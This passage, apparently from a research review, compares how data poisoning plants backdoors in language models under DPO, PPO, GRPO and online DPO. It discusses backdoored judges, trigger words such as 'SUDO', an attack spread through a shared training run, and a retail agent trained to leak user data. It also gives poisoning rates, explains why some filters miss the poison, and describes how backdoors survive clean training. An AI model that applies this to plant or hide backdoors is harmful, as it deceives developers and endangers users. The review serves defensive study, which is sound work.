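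This result is limited because the test prompts came from the same Anthropic collection as the training pairs, and the tables average over all 200 test prompts, so they don't show how well the backdoor worked on each topic. The paper also doesn't state whether the supervised fine-tuning before DPO used poisoned data. If it did, that fine-tuning may account for part of the DPO stage's success.

### The same poison on newer models

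*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* offers a much closer comparison, although its purpose was to study combinations of poison across training stages. For both DPO and PPO, it started from the same fine-tuned models, used the same Anthropic pairs, added the same trigger sentence and reversed labels at random. It also tested the final policies on the same kind of held-out harmful requests and counted compliance in the same way. The table compares the two methods.

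| Where the poison was | DPO | PPO with a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs only | 92.8% success at a 1.5% rate, 100% at 2% | Near zero at a 5% rate |
| Fine-tuning data only | 0% with up to 4% of refusals poisoned | Near zero with 2% of refusals poisoned |
| Both | 100% with 0.5% of refusals and 1% of pairs | High with 2% of refusals and 5% of pairs, except on Qwen3 1.7B |

The first row is the best available evidence that DPO passes on a backdoor more easily than PPO. Nobody selected the pairs, and the fine-tuning data was clean, yet DPO produced a nearly perfect backdoor, while PPO produced almost no backdoor with more than three times as much poison.

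The test on Llama-3 8B, which used different triggers in the two stages, is consistent with this. After DPO with 1% of the pairs poisoned, a clean reward model gave the answers an average score of −5.23 when the trigger from the preference pairs was present, against 1.14 with no trigger. The fine-tuning trigger still had a small effect, lowering the average to 0.44. Under PPO, neither trigger had much effect, even with 3% of the pairs poisoned.

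The comparison isn't fully matched. For DPO, the researchers trained all of the model's weights and set β to 0.1. For PPO, they trained with LoRA and set the penalty to 0.3, after raising the learning rate to make up for the smaller set of trainable weights. Under the exact solution, a penalty three times as large requires a reward gap three times as wide to have the same effect. A poisoned reward model might well produce the smaller gap but not the larger one, so the higher penalty alone could explain some of PPO's apparent resistance.

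According to the paper's text, the 92.8% figure is for Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model. The grid with the 100% figure at 2% is also labeled Qwen3 1.7B, but that label may be wrong, because the matching PPO grid has the same label and it must be wrong there. If the label is correct, the contrast between DPO and PPO is even sharper, because Qwen3 1.7B was the only model that fully resisted the attack through PPO.

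This result seems to contradict the appendix of Pathmanathan and colleagues, where DPO and PPO did about equally well with 10% random poison. The difference may come from the starting policies. The later study's heavy refusal training left PPO few harmful answers to reinforce, while DPO could learn them directly from the stored pairs. The earlier study used base models without that training, which probably wrote harmful answers often enough for PPO to reinforce them. If so, DPO's disadvantage should grow with the strength of the refusal training. An experiment could test this by varying only the amount of refusal training.

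DPO also made better use of poison split between the fine-tuning refusals and the preference pairs. The researchers compared budgets by adding the two rates, so poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the pairs counted as 1.5%, the same as poisoning 1.5% of the pairs alone. But the two datasets differ greatly in size. If the researchers used the whole harmlessness set, the first option corrupted about 22 refusals and 425 pairs, and the second about 638 pairs. The combination therefore reached 100% with roughly 30% fewer corrupted examples. Shifting more of the poison to the refusals was less successful, with 2% of the refusals and 0.5% of the pairs giving 60.8%.

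These figures are more alarming than the earlier ones for random poison, where poisoning 1% of the pairs had almost no effect on Llama 2 or Mistral over five epochs. Training every weight probably gives the model more capacity to learn a rule than training a small LoRA does. The later study also counted a bare offer to help as a success, while the earlier one scored how harmful the answers were.

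### Which kind of poison a judge makes

A judge with a planted trigger doesn't rank the dataset before it mislabels pairs, so its mistakes look much more like random poisoning than like the selected kind. The random columns of the table above are therefore the ones to apply to a backdoored judge, rather than the 0.5% figure.

The corrupted judge described earlier has an effective poisoning rate of 0.8%, which falls between the 0.5% and 1% rates at which random poison had almost no effect in the DPO runs on Llama 2 and Mistral. In the later study, preference poison alone reached 92.8% only at a rate of 1.5%. A judge that reverses 80% of its triggered verdicts would need the trigger in about one prompt in 53 to produce that rate, and in about one in 16 to produce the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed under PPO. One in 53 is still frequent for a secret word, but a common topic could easily appear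 that often. The later study suggests that a smaller share would be enough if the developer also fine-tunes on the answers that the judge preferred.

An attacker could make a judge's poison more like the selected kind by writing some of the prompts and adding the trigger only to those most likely to draw one plainly harmful answer and one refusal. The attacker doesn't need to know the policy's internals, but does need influence over the data as well as the judge.

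A backdoored judge might also place some of its false labels on influential pairs without an attacker choosing them. A judge usually reverses a verdict most reliably when it can clearly tell which answer is harmful, and its labels are close to random when both answers are middling. Its false labels would then fall mostly on pairs with a sharp contrast, which a clean policy often ranks with confidence. The overlap figures suggest that this effect would be modest. If Llama 2 and Mistral, trained on identical data, agree on almost none of their most influential pairs, a judge built from a third model is unlikely to find many of them by chance.

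A trigger helps such a judge more than selecting which pairs to poison does. Pathmanathan and colleagues also swapped labels without adding a trigger, which corresponds to a judge that is always biased. On Mistral, poisoning 25% of the pairs by selection in this attack had the same effect as poisoning 50% at random, and even random poisoning with a trigger was far more efficient. Without a trigger, every false label competes with honest ones on similar prompts. Honest pairs almost never contain the trigger word, so the only data that contradicts the false labels about it comes from triggered pairs that the judge happens to label correctly.

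The filters that Pathmanathan and colleagues tried offer little protection against this kind of poison. Besides removing pairs by their loss, they looked for poisoned pairs that stood apart in the model's internal representations, and for clusters in the gradients. Neither method separated poisoned from clean pairs, even in datasets with 5% poison. The few gradient clusters that were mostly poisoned had only one to five pairs each. None of the filters caught random poison, including the one that caught most of the selected pairs.

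## Evidence from training with live scoring

The filters that Pathmanathan and colleagues tried all search a stored dataset for poisoned pairs. When a judge scores answers during training, the developer has only a list of prompts to search. A judge with a planted trigger can reward the planted behaviour throughout the run, but only after the policy first produces it.

In GRPO, a first planted answer gets a strong push. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, calculate the effect of answers that score 1 in a group where the others score 0. If such answers make up a share $f$ of the group, their normalized score multiplied by that share comes to

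$$f \times \frac{1-\mu}{\sigma_S} = \sqrt{f(1-f)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma_S$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, as before. In a group of 12, the push is zero with no planted answers, 0.28 with one, 0.5 with six (the maximum), and zero again with twelve. A single planted answer already gets more than half the maximum.

In GRPO, the size of the judge's preference cancels out. If the other answers tie at 1, a score of 2 for the planted answer reinforces it exactly as strongly as a score of 9. In PPO on a reward model, by contrast, the margin has to be large relative to β. In practice the other answers rarely tie, and a slight preference can disappear in the ordinary variation of the scores. But many GRPO runs lack the β penalty for moving away from the reference model, since Blagoev and colleagues cite several recent recipes that drop it.

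Tong and colleagues used their backdoored judges only to grade finished models. No published study seems to have used one in online AI feedback or GRPO, so the evidence that follows is indirect.

### Verdicts that reverse during GRPO

The closest match is the attack in *bi-GRPO* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025). A safety classifier without a backdoor, Llama-Guard-3-8B, labelled each new answer safe or unsafe. A fixed rule then rewarded safe answers to ordinary prompts and unsafe answers to the same prompts with the trigger "SUDO" added. Together, the classifier and the rule behave like a judge that reverses its verdicts when the trigger is present. The attacker runs the whole training process, so the experiment shows what training with such a judge could produce, but gives little evidence about whether a developer would notice.

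Ji and colleagues trained three chat models that already refused most harmful requests, using 1,000 prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. They define attack success as the share of answers to harmful requests that Llama-Guard labels unsafe. With the trigger, it was between 98.8% and 100% for every model on all five test sets. Llama-Guard had also supplied the rewards, and the models might have learned to exploit its quirks, so Ji and colleagues checked Llama 2 7B with a second classifier. They also attacked the same model with their own version of Rando and Tramèr's method, which uses a poisoned reward model and PPO. The table gives the range across the five test sets.

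| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Llama-Guard, with trigger | Llama-Guard, no trigger | Second classifier, with trigger | Second classifier, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with reversed verdicts | 98.8–99.7% | 0.2–12.1% | 88.7–96.4% | 0.3–15.5% |
| PPO with poisoned reward model | 45.4–93.8% | 32.6–84.1% | 85.4–94.8% | 37.8–74.3% |

The two attacks worked about equally often with the trigger, as measured by the second classifier. But the PPO policy also complied with many harmful requests without the trigger, which would reveal the backdoor. Its answers were often useless too, such as the single word "Awesome!" with the trigger or an empty reply without it.

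The comparison is biased in GRPO's favour. Ji and colleagues explicitly rewarded safe behaviour without the trigger, and added rewards for length and format. They also scored the triggered and ordinary answers to each prompt jointly, which a judge reading one answer at a time can't do. Of the three versions they compared, the closest to a real backdoored judge scored every answer separately and added the trigger to a random half of the prompts. It did worst, both in triggered attacks and in staying safe without the trigger. Even in that version, half the prompts contained the trigger, whereas a secret word in a real dataset might appear in one prompt in a hundred.

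Ji and colleagues' backdoor generalized well across topics. When they trained only on prompts about non-violent crime, attack success was above 96% in nearly all ten categories of harm. By contrast, Rando and Tramèr's single-topic backdoor, which passed through a reward model, stayed mostly within its topic.

Part of the success may come from the length reward, which favoured a long evasive answer over a flat refusal on triggered prompts. This could have moved the policy away from refusing before it wrote anything unsafe. The safety reward alone would rarely have had anything to reinforce at first, because clean Llama 2 gave an unsafe answer to at most 5.6% of requests in any test set. Ji and colleagues don't test this explanation separately.

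### Waiting for a first success

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a backdoor without changing the scoring. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), a program checks each answer, for example against the known solution to a maths problem. The researchers mixed 200 poisoned prompts into 8,000 to 13,000 ordinary ones. Each poisoned prompt combined a solvable problem with a harmful request, under long instructions that served as the trigger. Under these instructions, the policy could earn the reward for the problem if it answered both, but not if it refused.

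Across five models and three kinds of task, the share of triggered harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 9–25% to 60–76%. Training on clean data alone barely changed this share. GRPO with rule-based scoring does resist poisoned preference labels, as *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* argues, but these results show that poisoned prompts can still introduce a backdoor. A backdoored judge would create the same imbalance between refusing and complying without the attached problem.

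The choice of prompts shows how much a first success matters. Guo, Shi and colleagues sampled answers from several other models and kept prompts that sometimes drew a harmful answer that also solved the problem. Without this filter, attack success on one benchmark fell from 59.0% to 9.3%. They then preferred prompts on which success varied most across samples, and omitting that step lowered attack success to 42.6%. Both results fit the formula above, in which the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all score the same and most from a group in which half succeed. A judge's trigger would occur on prompts that had not been selected this way, so its backdoor should start more slowly.

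The researchers also compared training methods. Supervised fine-tuning needed only about 50 poisoned examples to match what GRPO achieved with 200, and reinforcement learning through a poisoned reward model was the least effective. But GRPO's backdoor carried over much better to tasks unlike any in the poisoned prompts. On two benchmarks of harmful agent tasks and harmful code, it succeeded 81.9% of the time, compared with 38.9% for fine-tuning with the same 200 examples. The comparison did not include DPO.

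GRPO can also fail to get started, as Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found while building a defence in *From Poisoned to Aware*. They planted five backdoors by fine-tuning, then used GRPO to train each model to name its trigger. The model proposed eight candidate triggers for each of 100 prompts. The reward was based on how often a candidate set off the planted behaviour in a frozen copy of the poisoned model when attached to ten test prompts, with a bonus for short candidates. An honest language-model judge decided whether the behaviour had appeared.

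At first the models almost never guessed anything useful, so nearly all the rewards were close to zero. The occasional good guess gave too weak a signal to make similar guesses more likely, and training settled on poor candidates. Shen and colleagues therefore stored the best past answers and replaced 10% of the new answers with them at each step. If a behaviour appears once in 1,000 samples, replaying it in one sample in ten makes it about 100 times as common in the training data.

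With replay, the average reward for the "SUDO" model jumped from near zero to about 0.8 within roughly 20 steps. Three other models showed similar jumps. For the fifth, whose backdoor made it write insecure code, reward rose gradually because many phrases other than the real trigger also produced insecure code and received some reward. Such partial credit could let a policy move toward a planted answer in small steps. In the "SUDO" run, a candidate containing "SUDO" and some extra text scored 0.833, compared with 0.975 for the exact word and 0.09 for an early wrong guess.

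The same problem arises with a backdoored judge when the policy almost always refuses, unless the judge also scores evasive answers above refusals. A developer who replays high-scoring answers to make training more efficient would also replay planted ones, since they score well. Shen and colleagues' task may exaggerate the difficulty, because guessing an unknown string is harder than producing a harmful answer that a pretrained model can already write.

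### Planted answers from other participants

In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev and colleagues studied decentralized GRPO, in which several computers each hold a model, exchange the answers they generate, and train on the shared collection. A malicious participant supplies the planted behaviour in its answers, so the policy doesn't have to find it. In most experiments, one of the four participants was malicious and contributed a quarter of the answers. The models had 1.5 billion parameters, and a simple check rewarded correct final answers in the required format.

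The attacker submitted correct solutions to maths problems with the phrase "All hail to the thief" in the reasoning. The phrase did not affect the check, so the answers earned full reward. GRPO applies one score to every word of an answer, so it reinforced the phrase along with the solution. Within about 40 training steps, the honest models wrote it in nearly all their answers. Other attacks taught them to treat 2 + 2 as 5 (about 90% success) or to load a code library that the attacker might own (over 50%). Penalties for diverging from the reference model, with weights of 0.01 and 0.1, did little to stop the phrase from spreading.

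The planted behaviour appears without any trigger in the prompt, so these aren't hidden backdoors. The scoring didn't favour the behaviour, but the attacker attached it to answers that were otherwise good, so it was enough that the check failed to penalize it.

As a defence, Blagoev and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter judge read every answer and set the reward to zero if it found something malicious. The judge completely stopped the attacks using the phrase and the code library, but not an attack that taught the models to write needlessly long but correct solutions. The judge needed to write out its criticism before deciding. It accepted 3.75% of the answers containing the phrase with that step, and 86% without it. However, the step also reduced the share of good solutions it accepted from 95% to about 75%.

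If an attacker had trained that judge to overlook the phrase, the judge would have let the poisoned answers through while still blocking other attacks. The main obstacle to a rare response-side trigger under live scoring is that the policy would never write the trigger by chance. Combining poisoned answers with a compromised judge removes that obstacle, but it requires a training system that accepts answers from outside, which an ordinary GRPO run does not.

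Blagoev and colleagues also had the policy judge the incoming answers itself. The models ended up accepting everything, because training rewarded good solutions but not correct rejections. A developer who uses the policy as its own judge could thus lose the protection without any planted trigger.

### Clean rewards and an existing backdoor

A policy may already contain a backdoor when live scoring begins, for example from DPO on a tampered judge's labels. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning with honest rewards removes such a backdoor. Their policy was a 7-billion-parameter agent that handled retail customer requests by calling software tools. They fine-tuned it on 4,000 examples. In 200 of these, disguised as normal work, a trigger in a tool's output led the agent to send user data to an outside server. Attack success is the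 share of tasks in which the agent sent the data when the trigger was present.

They then ran GRPO on 200 clean tasks without the trigger, rewarding the agent only for completing the task. Task success rose from 35.4% to 44.6% after one pass through the data and stayed at about 45% for two more passes. Attack success barely changed, from 99.7% before GRPO to 99.6% at the end.

The trigger never appeared during training, so the agent had no occasion to leak data. Including the trigger might not have helped much, because the reward depended only on finishing the task, and an agent can leak data and still finish it.

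In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, by contrast, PPO with a clean reward model almost eliminated a jailbreak backdoor planted during fine-tuning, even though those runs didn't include the trigger either. That reward model scored harmlessness, so PPO strengthened refusals on the kind of request the backdoor exploited, and the refusals apparently carried over to triggered requests. The agent's reward for completing retail tasks taught it nothing about leaking data. Its fine-tuning data also contained a much larger share of poison.

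The false arithmetic attack in *Hail to the Thief* supports this explanation. With an honest judge, the models learned the wrong sum until about step 50, then unlearned it even though the attacker was still taking part. Here the judge could detect the bad behaviour and mark it down.

Clean live scoring can therefore remove a planted behaviour when the scores penalize that behaviour or something close to it. A backdoored judge doesn't correct the behaviour when the trigger is present, so if a developer runs DPO on one judge's labels and then uses the same judge for live scoring, the second stage probably won't repair the damage. Switching to an independent judge should help most with behaviours that the new judge also penalizes on ordinary prompts, such as compliance with harmful requests. To remove an action that appears only under the trigger, the developer would need to include the trigger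 in training without knowing what it is.

### Online DPO

In all of the GRPO experiments, unlike in ordinary DPO, the policy writes new answers during training and the training rule comes from reinforcement learning. Online DPO, which Guo, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes only the first of these, so testing it can show which difference affects the spread of a backdoor. Their version samples two answers per prompt, and the later version by Swamy and colleagues samples 25.

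| Method | Source of the answers | Source of the scores | Training rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | Stored file | Judge, before training | DPO loss |
| Online DPO | Current policy | Judge, during training | DPO loss |
| GRPO with a judge | Current policy | Judge, during training | Reinforcement learning |
| PPO | Current policy | Reward model trained on the judge's verdicts | Reinforcement learning |

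The simplified policy from the earlier comparison, which has only two possible answers, shows what to expect. Let $p$ be the probability of the planted answer on a triggered prompt. A stored pair that contains the planted answer and a refusal gives an initial gradient of β/2, whatever the value of $p$. Online DPO gives the same gradient when it draws such a pair, but it draws one with probability only $2p(1-p)$. If the judge always prefers the planted answer, the average initial gradient is

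$$2p(1-p)\times\frac{\beta}{2} = \beta\,p(1-p)$$

The reinforcement learning gradient was the reward gap times the same $p(1-p)$. By this calculation, DPO's advantage with rare behaviour comes from the stored answers, not its loss. With β at 0.1 and $p$ at 0.001, the gradient from the stored pair is about 500 times the average gradient from online DPO.

That ratio shrinks quickly if the policy starts to learn. When the planted answer and the refusal are equally likely, half of all sampled pairs contain one of each. The DPO loss gives these pairs a weight of about 0.33, down from 0.5 at the start, because the policy has already moved partway toward the judge's preference. The average gradient is then about 170 times its starting value. In online DPO, as in GRPO, a rare trigger should have almost no effect for some time, and then its effect should rise rapidly.

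A preference that applies to every prompt can affect training immediately. When Guo, Zhang and colleagues told their judge to favour short answers, the policy already wrote answers of different lengths, so the judge could favour the shorter ones from the first step.

When ordinary DPO suppresses a refusal, unrelated text can take its place. Fresh answers may also change this outcome, because under online DPO the policy would soon write that text and the judge would compare it with other answers. A backdoored judge could then steer the policy from vague or broken replies toward the planted answer. Ordinary DPO can do this only if the stored pairs happen to cover such replies. This is a prediction, since none of the online DPO studies described here used a poisoned judge.
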